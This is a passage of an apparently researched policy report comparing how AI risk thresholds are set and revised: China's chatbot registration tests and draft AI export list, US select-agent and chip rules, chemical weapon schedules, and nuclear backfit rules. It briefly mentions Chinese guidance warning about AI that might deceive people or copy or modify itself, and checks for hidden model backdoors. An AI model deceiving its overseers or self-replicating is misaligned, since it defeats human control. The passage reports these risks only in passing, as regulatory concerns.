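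The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. It is a "recommended" standard, so it isn't legally binding by itself, but according to its introduction it supports registration, and a company that ignored it would have little chance of registering its service. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so they saw its numerical requirements early.

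Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", from inciting subversion or separatism to promoting terrorism or pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as damage to their health, reputation or privacy;
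- two failures in sensitive services such as medical information, namely grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones.

The list mainly covers content, discrimination, commercial violations and individual rights, rather than cyber or biological capability. An answer explaining how to make a nerve agent might count as endangering national security, but the output tests don't measure whether a model could help a novice make one. The standard's cybersecurity provisions protect the model itself, for instance by requiring checks for hidden backdoors. A model with Mythos's ability to find software flaws could pass if its sampled answers were acceptable.

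### Passing and failing the test

| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 2,000 questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the listed risks, in both checks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on the first two groups | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | 300 | At most 5% refused |
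| Training data | None | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of all data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

The company writes the questions itself and must update them at least once a month.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot. Reviewers accept 923 of 1,000 ordinary answers (92.3%) and the software accepts 911 (91.1%), both of which pass. The chatbot also passes on the questions it should refuse, refusing 287 of 300 (95.7%). But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), and the limit is 15. Under GB/T 45654, failing any one of these measures makes the whole output assessment "non-compliant".

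After the company loosens its filter, the chatbot refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer (4%), but it refuses only 283 of those it should refuse (94.3%), two short of the pass mark. To pass both tests, the company needs a filter that distinguishes better between the two sets. A chatbot can't pass both tests by refusing everything, whereas it could meet xAI's limit that way.

TC260 was less strict in the 2024 document. It let a company explain why it had missed a requirement or prove that a different measure was equally safe, and the report could conclude that the requirements were "partially met".

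A single pass mark for all 31 risks can hide a serious weakness in one of them. The bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on privacy, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A chatbot that got all ten wrong would lose one percentage point. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's analysis of the May 2024 draft, points out that the tests also don't include deliberate attempts to trick the model.

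### Where officials still have discretion

Because the numbers are public, a developer can run the whole test itself and fix problems before it applies for registration. It can also plan ahead, since the 31 risks and the pass marks for answers and refusals stayed the same from the February 2024 document to the 2025 national standard, which appeared online four months before it took effect. The 2025 standard did change the rule on users who enter illegal content. It lets each company decide how many violations trigger measures such as suspension, whereas the 2024 document set the limit at three in a row or five in a day.

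In practice, the published pass marks are only a minimum. Provincial offices often demand higher scores, according to a Bit Wise account of a report by NetEase, which sells compliance services. NetEase advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97%, not 95%, and to write 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. The two-point difference matters. In a sample of 300 questions it should refuse, a model with a true refusal rate of 96% would reach the published 95% mark about 85% of the time, but a 97% mark only about 24% of the time. A developer that relied on the published mark would probably fail with such a model if its provincial office required 97%.

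Officials also run their own tests, which they don't publish. The industry insiders Bit Wise interviewed all expected these tests to focus on content, but none could point to an official description of them. The CAC can ask for another round until it is satisfied, so a company can't confidently promise its customers a launch date. One lawyer said the agency was struggling with the number of filings and was considering using the thorough process only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline registration and reduce companies' costs. A company must also repeat its internal assessment after an "important" update, which the standard doesn't define.

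Officials have the most discretion over political content. The 90% pass mark is exact, but someone first has to decide whether each answer harms "the national image" or spreads "false and harmful information". An answer acceptable in March may be unacceptable in April if the official position changes, which is one reason for the monthly updates. If a company's reviewers accepted 92% of its answers and an official accepted only 85% of the same answers, the company would have no firm basis in the standard for defending its count.

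### Frontier dangers in Chinese documents

TC260-003 mentioned frontier dangers in one sentence, in which TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use for malware or for biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for any of these dangers. The May 2024 draft of the national standard omitted the sentence, and so do the final requirements.

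These dangers have since received more attention in guidance. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, contains more than 30 measures for developing, deploying, operating and using AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model and should check outside tools for vulnerabilities. Such measures are good practice, but they don't set a capability level at which a developer must withhold a model. TC260 had produced version 3.0 by September 2026, and that month China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and AI's biological risks (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026). A standards body has also published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, according to AI Safety in China's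 *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

Chinese legislation has moved more slowly. Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law directs the state to strengthen AI risk prevention and security supervision but gives companies no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans without publishing an official draft.

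The CAC did issue binding rules in April 2026, but they address a different danger, from services that imitate a human personality to form lasting emotional relationships with users. According to the University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation, every provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment, whether or not it judges the risk serious, when the service launches, undergoes a major technical change, or reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provider must also show a reminder to anyone who uses the service for more than two hours at a stretch.

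The rules took effect on 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba decided to switch off customised agents by that date in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's main chatbot apps, according to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). The user thresholds are easy to check, but they don't measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

### The October 2026 export list

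On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's published export control catalogue (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited category and need a licence to export those in the restricted category (Hogan Lovells, *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide*). The additions wouldn't stop a company from launching a model inside China.

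Unlike the registration standard, the draft covers some dangerous cyber capabilities. It would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws, according to the ministry's answers to reporters in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The ministry said attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure or military systems.

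The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions, according to the magazine journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to compute;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A developer can check the first two conditions itself, and the compute figure is the same as California's. The third condition, like "state-of-the-art" in the unpublished US framework, depends on what competitors release, and the developer would also need to know whose ranking counts.

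Agents have separate numerical thresholds. One sufficient condition is the ability to divide a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, dividing it with 80% accuracy and completing the steps with a 90% success rate. Another is the ability to choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy. As with AISI's cyber tests, the results would depend on the tasks and the effort allowed.

The draft's exemptions are broad. It covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US letter on Fable 5, by contrast, required a licence for any foreign access. China would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, and would grant licences for new open-source releases nearly automatically.

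By 荣's reading, the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would therefore escape the restrictions despite having more than two trillion parameters, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would not. Exempting open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, as it is in the US framework. It makes more sense as a way to keep valuable private technology under Chinese control. 荣 traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta, a deal Beijing blocked in April 2026.

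The ministries took public comments until 15 November, including on the technical thresholds. The commerce ministry says that it consulted major companies before publishing the draft and that most of the listed technologies have specific technical indicators, which should make the rules more predictable. It promises to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. That approach works better for protecting a commercial lead than for controlling a lasting danger, a limitation it shares with the EU's compute threshold.

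Companies got less notice of the interim rules, which apply from the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect. During that period, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. It must report who will receive the technology, where, for what purpose and at what expected price. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete, and the ministry can extend it to other situations by issuing a notice.

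Exporters could also have no time to adjust to the final catalogue. The ministries published the draft of an earlier revision in December 2022 and the final version a year later, with 134 items instead of 164, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023). Exporters had a year to study the draft, but the final version took effect immediately.

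## How control lists for pathogens, chemicals and computing are revised

Governments wrote technical criteria for dangerous goods long before they began to review AI models. The United States lists pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may hold only if it registers. The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention share a list of chemicals that they must declare and open to inspection. The US Commerce Department publishes the encryption key lengths and chip speeds above which an exporter may need a licence. Officials have had to revise all three lists as the science advanced, and revisions have taken from one day to almost five years.

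### What belongs on the select agents list

A "select agent" is a pathogen or toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health, animals or plants. Laboratories can still do research on a listed agent, but to hold it they must register with the Federal Select Agent Program and keep plans for safety, security and accidents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program together. Stricter security rules apply to "Tier 1" agents, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse.

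Congress wrote the listing factors into a 2002 law. The health secretary must consider how an agent affects human health, how contagious it is, how it reaches people, and whether effective treatments and vaccines exist. The secretary may add other criteria, such as the needs of children. The agriculture secretary applies similar factors to animals and plants. In 2018 Congress also required the agriculture secretary to consider whether listing an agent would harm research on the disease enough to outweigh the risk the agent poses. An AI regulator with that duty would have to consider, for example, whether restricting a model that finds software flaws would hurt the people fixing them more than it would hurt attackers.

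The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024), the health department's most recent rule on the list, divides the factors into more specific ones, including the share of patients who die, the agent's stability in air and the ease of producing it. The factors have no weights, so nobody can calculate whether an agent belongs on the list, and the same is true of the EU's criteria for designating a model. But a scientist who wants to change the list knows what evidence to bring, and the department has to answer using the same factors.

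The law requires a review at least every two years. The latest completed one began with a public notice in March 2020, and an advisory committee met seven times that year to consider the comments. The formal proposal didn't appear until January 2024, and the final rules followed on 17 December 2024. They took effect 30 days later, almost five years after the first notice. According to the agriculture department's rule, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (Federal Register, 2024), the review started within two years of the end of the previous one. On that reading, the law sets a deadline only for starting a review.

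The review removed five agents and added none, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. The others were African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen. Of the 335 comments on the 2020 notice, 325 supported removing at least one *Brucella* species, because people rarely catch the disease from each other, few die of it and antibiotics work. Researchers complained that the rules had held back better tests and vaccines and discouraged people from entering the field. The change still took more than four years.

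Nine out of ten commenters opposed moving Nipah virus into Tier 1, but the department moved it anyway, citing its spread between people and an estimated fatality rate of 40% to 100%. The department agreed that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin don't meet the standard for Tier 1, but kept them there because the toxin itself is in Tier 1, and laboratories would have struggled to apply two sets of rules to such closely related material.

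The department also dropped a plan to narrow the name of the monkeypox entry to the one variant the department regulates. Diagnostic tests often couldn't tell the two variants apart, so the department still treats a sample of unknown type as a select agent. AI reviewers have a similar problem distinguishing models that help a novice from models that replace an expert. If the available tests can't reliably separate the two, a law that depends on the difference will be hard to apply.

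### Adding an agent overnight

The regular review is too slow for a sudden danger, so the CDC also has an emergency procedure. On 17 November 2021, its rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) listed viruses made by deliberately adding virulence genes from the original SARS virus to the virus that causes COVID-19, and took effect the same day. US law lets an agency skip advance notice if it has "good cause" and gives its reasons. The CDC argued that nobody was overseeing these experiments, that it couldn't predict how dangerous the resulting viruses would be, and that a release could be disastrous.

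Laboratories had 30 days to report that they held such a virus and 90 days to register and meet the other requirements. The public could comment for two months, and the CDC published a final rule in March 2023. The Federal Select Agent Program (2022) told laboratories that it had used the same procedure before, including for the 1918 influenza virus.

The CDC estimated that a laboratory already in the programme would spend about $67 to update its registration, while a typical newcomer would spend about $79,000. A sudden change to an AI criterion could likewise cost a new competitor far more than a company with an established testing team.

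The 2021 entry covers any virus made in a certain way instead of naming one, which partly addresses an objection raised in a comment on the 2024 rule. The commenter argued that a list can't keep up with engineered and unknown agents, and wanted a programme based on tiers of risk. The health department replied that the statute requires it to keep a list, though it might consider more tiers at the next review.

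### The chemical schedules and the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts listed chemicals into three schedules, mainly by weighing their danger against their peaceful uses. According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the treaty, countries deciding on Schedule 1 should consider three things:

- whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon;
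- whether it otherwise poses a high risk, for example because it closely resembles a listed agent or is the last ingredient needed to make one;
- whether it has little or no peaceful use.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those it may make in bulk. A chemical's schedule determines what a country must declare and which sites inspectors may visit.

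A single negative vote can block an amendment to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but *Article XV* sets an easier procedure for changing the schedules. Any member may propose a change. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it is approved. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the annual conference of all members. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it, so even an uncontested change can take about a year.

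Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had never changed its schedules before 2019. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by the Soviet Union. A woman in a nearby town later died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle containing it. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement.

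*Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) describes how the members then reached agreement. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks in October 2018, and Russia made its own five-part proposal a month later. The Council backed the joint proposal and rejected Russia's, and Russia then objected to the joint one. Russia eventually dropped the fifth part of its proposal, which the OPCW's staff had found didn't meet the listing guidelines, and the conference approved both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The guidelines helped by giving the two sides a technical reason to drop a disputed item during a bitter political quarrel.

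The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, as the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) had announced. That was more than 19 months after the first proposal. Governments could prepare because the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) was available almost five months earlier. But advance notice can also help someone avoid a rule. Countries didn't have to declare facilities they had already dismantled, and Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were developed. An AI developer with six months' notice of a stricter threshold might likewise rush to release a model before the threshold took effect.

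Western governments knew about Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing attention to a new class of weapon. Their reasons illustrate the case for keeping a threshold secret, but the omission also left the agents outside the inspection system for more than two decades after the treaty opened for signature. The schedules changed only about ten years after a former Soviet chemist had published the agents' structures.

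Three of the four new entries cover whole families of chemicals, but the fourth names a single compound, so a chemist could make a closely related compound that isn't listed. Costanzi and Koblentz want members to add the rest of that compound's family, another Novichok family, and more of the carbamates, which are a different class of nerve agent.

### The general ban behind the schedules

The Salisbury attack was illegal under the Chemical Weapons Convention even though Novichoks weren't on any of its schedules. Article II, as published on the OPCW website, defines every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general-purpose criterion. Under it, a factory may keep tonnes of chlorine to treat water, but chlorine that an army plans to release over a town is a chemical weapon.

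The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules list the chemicals that countries must report even when no one suspects those countries of bad intentions. The schedules don't define what is forbidden. If they omit a chemical, inspectors don't routinely see it, but using it as a weapon is still prohibited.

The EU has a similar arrangement for AI. The AI Act sets a general duty to assess systemic risks, and the Code of Practice names four such risks.

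But a general clause is less predictable for AI developers than for chemical companies. A chemical company knows whether it intends its products to harm people. Hardly any AI developer intends its model to help with a massacre, so a general AI clause would have to depend on what the developer should have foreseen, and reasonable people can disagree about that before a release. Officials could reasonably use such a clause to order a developer to assess a new danger, and fine the developer only after they have named the danger and given the developer time to respond.

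### Encryption key lengths

The computing lists describe products by their measurements, such as the length of an encryption key. A key is a secret number, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible value, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2^16) times as long to guess as a 40-bit one.

In the early 1990s, US companies could generally export mass-market software with encryption keys of up to 40 bits. Some sold a strong version at home and a weak one abroad. Computers soon became fast enough to break 40-bit keys in hours, and by the end of the decade the government had raised the limit to 56 bits. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

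From January 2000, the government let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The 56-bit threshold stayed in the rules, but in the terms used for AI, it changed from a decision threshold to a coverage trigger. Nearly all modern encryption is above it, but most of these products now qualify for simplified treatment. For some of the more sensitive ones, the exporter sends the Commerce Department a technical description and may generally ship to permitted customers after 30 days, even if the department hasn't replied. De Mooy's proposal to release an AI model by default if its review isn't finished in time would work in much the same way.

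The United States agrees its encryption thresholds with 41 other countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. Members meet every year and decide by consensus, and each country then changes its own rules. In deciding whether to list an item, they consider whether countries outside the group can supply it, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether officials can write a "clear and objective specification" of it. The specification test would also be useful for AI criteria. An encryption threshold of "more than 56 bits" meets it, but "state-of-the-art", reportedly part of the unpublished US framework, does not.

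Key length was also no longer enough as a measure, because some newer encryption methods, meant to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics. The Commerce Department added these methods to the list by type in 2019.

A threshold can cause harm long after it changes. In the 1990s, engineers built weak encryption keys into software to meet an export limit. In 2015, after the limit had ended, researchers found that many websites still supported these keys and that attackers could trick the sites into using them.

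### Chips designed to fall below the threshold

On 7 October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, citing military uses such as weapons design. BIS works with other departments to write the thresholds that determine which chips are restricted, and it has no fixed timetable for revising them. The thresholds took effect two weeks after publication, and BIS took comments afterwards.

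A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. First, its processing score had to be at least 4,800. The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores

312 × 16 = 4,992

Second, the chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Companies train large models on thousands of connected chips, so slower connections should make a chip less useful for that training.

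Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second, so it did not meet the second condition for control and needed no licence. The H800, a version of the more powerful H100, followed in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Nvidia broke no rule, and designing a product to fall below a threshold can be legitimate. If a carmaker fits a smaller engine to meet an emissions limit, the limit has worked. Such a design is gaming when it lowers the measured number but barely reduces the danger. Nvidia cut the A800's connection speed by a third, but engineers could work around much of that loss.

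In October 2023, BIS dropped connection speed from the measure and kept the threshold score of 4,800, so the A800 and H800 needed licences. It also added "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies from splitting a powerful processor into several small ones. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 came under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. For a middle band of weaker chips, BIS allowed some exports if the company gave 25 days' notice, which gave officials time to object.

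| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 thresholds | October 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

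Nvidia made the H20 in response to the new thresholds. One of them began at a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368. The H20 calculated much more slowly than the H100 but could read its memory faster, which matters a great deal for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence too, and in July it said it would grant licences.

Replacing a measure works, but officials always act late. The first gap stayed open for a year and the next for about a year and a half. Officials closed the second one by letter, which made the published thresholds a poor guide to what a company could sell. It might be better to publish each threshold's purpose alongside the number and warn that BIS will review any product just below the threshold, so that companies could at least see which designs risked being restricted.

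An AI developer could get under a compute threshold in a similar way, for instance by distilling a larger model into a smaller one.

### A model threshold that lasted four months

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS applied the same approach to AI models. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. It didn't cover open models, whose weights anyone could download. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open model, because controlling them would have achieved little.

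Developers could easily check the compute figure, but the exemption depended on what other companies released. If one of them released a stronger open model, a closed model could drop out of the controls without any official changing the rule. That made sense for export control, which aims to deny foreigners something they can't get elsewhere. For a danger such as help with a pathogen, it would mean that one careless release lowered the standard for everybody.

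Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would have burdened companies and damaged relations with countries that faced tighter limits. Developers that had spent four months preparing had wasted much of that effort. A published numerical threshold and a long notice period did not protect them from a change of government.

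BIS thus had no published threshold for models when it restricted Anthropic's by letter in June 2026.

### How a model differs from a pathogen

The biggest problem with the comparison is that a pathogen's properties are fairly stable, while a model's abilities can change with further training, the tools it can use and the computing power used to run it. Nipah virus will probably be about as deadly next year as it is now, so a slow review can still reach the right answer. A regulator that listed AI models by name, as the health department lists viruses, would have to reassess a model each time one of these factors changed.

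A laboratory can ask the select agents programme to exclude a weakened strain from its controls, and the programme must explain its decision in writing. If anyone then manipulates an excluded strain in a way that restores or increases its virulence, the controls apply again, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. An AI regulator could likewise clear a model in a specified form and require a new review if the developer retrains it or connects it to laboratory equipment. The AI regulator would find it harder to know which changes matter. Biologists have identified some of the genes that make a virus dangerous, but a developer may add a dangerous ability by training a model on something that looks unrelated.

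Chemicals and pathogens are also easier to identify than dangerous capabilities in AI models. A laboratory can test a sample for a listed agent, whatever its owner claims. No such test shows whether a model can help a novice make a weapon, and gathering evidence of this may take weeks of work with human participants.

AI criteria also have to cover models that nobody has built yet. The chip thresholds are therefore a closer match than the list of viruses, because the thresholds describe properties instead of naming specific items. But Nvidia fixes a chip's speed when designing it, and anyone can calculate the chip's score from the data sheet, whereas a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try.

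The difference in speed affects some parts of an AI criterion more than others. A description of harm goes out of date slowly, so it could go through a review like the one for select agents, with public comments and written reasons. The test tasks would need faster revision. If a cyber test from early 2020 had followed the *Brucella* timetable, its first revision would have taken effect in 2025, by which time every model the test was written for would have been obsolete.

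## What limits an agency that changes its approval criteria

When an agency revises a criterion, some companies have already spent money to meet the old one. How much US law protects them depends largely on whether they already have permission to operate. Under the backfit rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must justify most new demands it makes of a licensed nuclear plant's owner. A company still applying for permission has much less protection, as the Supreme Court's April 2025 decision on flavoured e-cigarettes showed.

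### Why the NRC limited its own power

A backfit is a change to a nuclear plant's equipment, design or procedures that the NRC requires after licensing the plant for construction or operation. The first backfit rule dates from 1970, when engineers kept developing new safety features. It let the agency require a backfit that gave "substantial, additional protection", but included no test for deciding whether a backfit met that standard.

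In practice, NRC staff didn't do the analysis, according to *Process for Backfitting Changes in Nuclear Plants Has Improved* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. While reviewing a licence application, the staff would ask whether the plant needed some extra safety measure. The utility usually installed it, though nobody had formally required it, because waiting for an answer would cost more. Two utilities bought instruments for about $100,000 per plant to measure a chemical that helps control the nuclear reaction. The NRC later decided that the accidents the instruments were meant to address posed no significant risk. Another change, to the testing of emergency diesel generators, made the generators less reliable. The industry estimated the cost of backfits at up to $90 million for each of the 35 oldest plants.

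Other critics thought the NRC required too few changes. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the 1970 rule hadn't made the agency systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement. The vague criterion had let the staff impose changes that did little good and overlook others that might have mattered.

### The two findings and the exceptions

The NRC tightened the rule in 1985. Under the current text, in eCFR's *Backfitting*, the agency must make two findings before it imposes a backfit:

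- the change will substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security;
- that increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for the plant.

The NRC must base both on a written analysis. Among other things, the analysis covers the cost of shutting the plant down for the work, whether added complexity could cause problems, and how the work fits with other changes under way. For a new plant, the protection starts when the NRC issues a construction permit or a combined licence to build and operate, so the owner has it before spending most of the money.

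A new staff interpretation of an old regulation also counts as a backfit. Without that clause, officials could tighten requirements by reading the existing text more strictly.

The NRC doesn't have to make the two findings if a change is needed to bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements or to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. The second exception also covers decisions to raise the level of protection that counts as adequate. The NRC must still document its reasons, but in an emergency it can do so after it acts.

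The adequate-protection exception took its present form because of a lawsuit by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The D.C. Circuit held in *Union of Concerned Scientists, et al., Petitioners v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) that the law requires adequate protection regardless of cost, and that the NRC may weigh costs only for improvements beyond that level. The court struck down the 1985 rule because it allowed costs to influence what counted as adequate. The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988, and the court upheld the new version the following year, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

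Plant owners can appeal if they think the staff have imposed a backfit without admitting it or have misused an exception. The plant operator Exelon won such an appeal in 2016. The staff had relied on the compliance exception, but the NRC's executive director for operations decided that it applies only when a plant fails to meet an established standard because of an omission or a mistake of fact, not when the staff adopt a new interpretation of the standard. Morgan Lewis' *Backfit Strategy Developments* (2016) notes that the director recognised the staff's technical concerns but decided the appeal on whether the exception applied.

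A right of appeal is less useful if companies are afraid to use it. *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) reports surveys in which plant owners worried that the NRC would see them as unresponsive if they appealed. An AI developer might also worry about this if the same officials will review its next model.

### The flood estimates after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off most of the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered every US plant to prepare to keep its reactors cool indefinitely without its normal power supply. The agency classed the requirement as adequate protection, so it didn't have to justify the cost.

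It also made owners re-estimate their flood and earthquake hazards using modern methods. Roughly two-thirds of US plants faced flooding hazards beyond those they were designed for, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019). At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate of flood height from intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the original one.

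The NRC's staff proposed a permanent rule requiring plants to protect their emergency equipment against the updated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement, along with requirements for staffing, training and drills. Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019) called the decision "somewhat of a surprise" and linked it to a renewed emphasis on backfit analysis.

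The majority gave different reasons for the two parts. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019) records that the commission found no basis for concluding that binding rules on staffing, training and drills would substantially increase protection beyond the existing orders and guidance. *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2019) explains that a general requirement on the updated hazards would conflict with the backfit rule. The agency would instead decide plant by plant whether owners had to make changes.

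Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenting commissioners, called this a "complete U-turn" in a letter to senators published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2019). He wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found the updated standards necessary for adequate protection, and that no commenter on the proposal had questioned the need to protect the equipment. If he was right, the requirement belonged under the exception and its cost was irrelevant. The disagreement was therefore largely about the meaning of "adequate", which neither the rule nor the underlying law defines.

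In *UCS views on backfitting and forward-fitting policy* (2020), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the NRC applies the backfit rule in a way that blocks important improvements. His examples include filtered vents, which would trap radioactive material released in an accident, and faster removal of spent fuel from cooling pools. He objects in particular to how the NRC calculated benefits. It counted radiation only within 50 miles of a plant, left out terrorist attacks, and valued each person-rem avoided (a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed) at $2,000, which he considered outdated.

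Suppose a filter costs $3 million and would prevent an expected 50 person-rem a year over the 20 years a plant has left to run. Counting only the radiation avoided, the benefit is

50 × 20 × $2,000 = $2 million

The filter fails the cost test. At $4,000 per person-rem, the benefit would be $4 million, and the same filter at the same plant would pass.

The backfit rule was only partly responsible for the slow pace after Fukushima, because the NRC also spent years merging several rulemakings. Still, the emergency orders came within about a year, while the permanent rule took effect eight and a half years after the accident and left out the updated hazards. The backfit rule seems to work well for routine improvements, where engineers can estimate the benefit. It works less well for rare disasters, because the benefit depends on events that may never have happened at any US plant. Most of the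 dangers that AI reviewers worry about are also rare events that may never have happened.

Approval of a design doesn't always protect a company from new requirements, even if it hasn't built anything yet. In 2006 the NRC approved the reactor design for two new units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, but it later required the design to meet a new rule on aircraft impacts. That took three redesigns and more than two years, according to an investor in nuclear companies cited in Reason's *Nuclear Power Regulators Scrap Rule Saying New Reactors Must Withstand 9/11-Style Plane* (2026). In July 2026 the NRC proposed limiting changes during construction by no longer accepting "increased standardization" as a reason for altering a certified design, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal probably wouldn't have helped Vogtle, because the aircraft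 rule had a different purpose.

### The e-cigarette applications

Since 2009, US law has required companies to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new tobacco product. In 2016 the FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes and the liquids used in them, thousands of which were already on sale. An applicant must show that its product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". For a fruit-flavoured liquid, the FDA weighs how much it helps adult smokers give up cigarettes against how much it attracts teenagers.

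The FDA told applicants in its guidance that it didn't generally expect them to need long-term studies and might accept other scientifically sound evidence, but it didn't promise that any particular kind of evidence would be enough. In 2021 it refused applications from two makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids. They had supplied no randomised trial, no study following users over time, and no equally reliable evidence that their flavours helped smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did.

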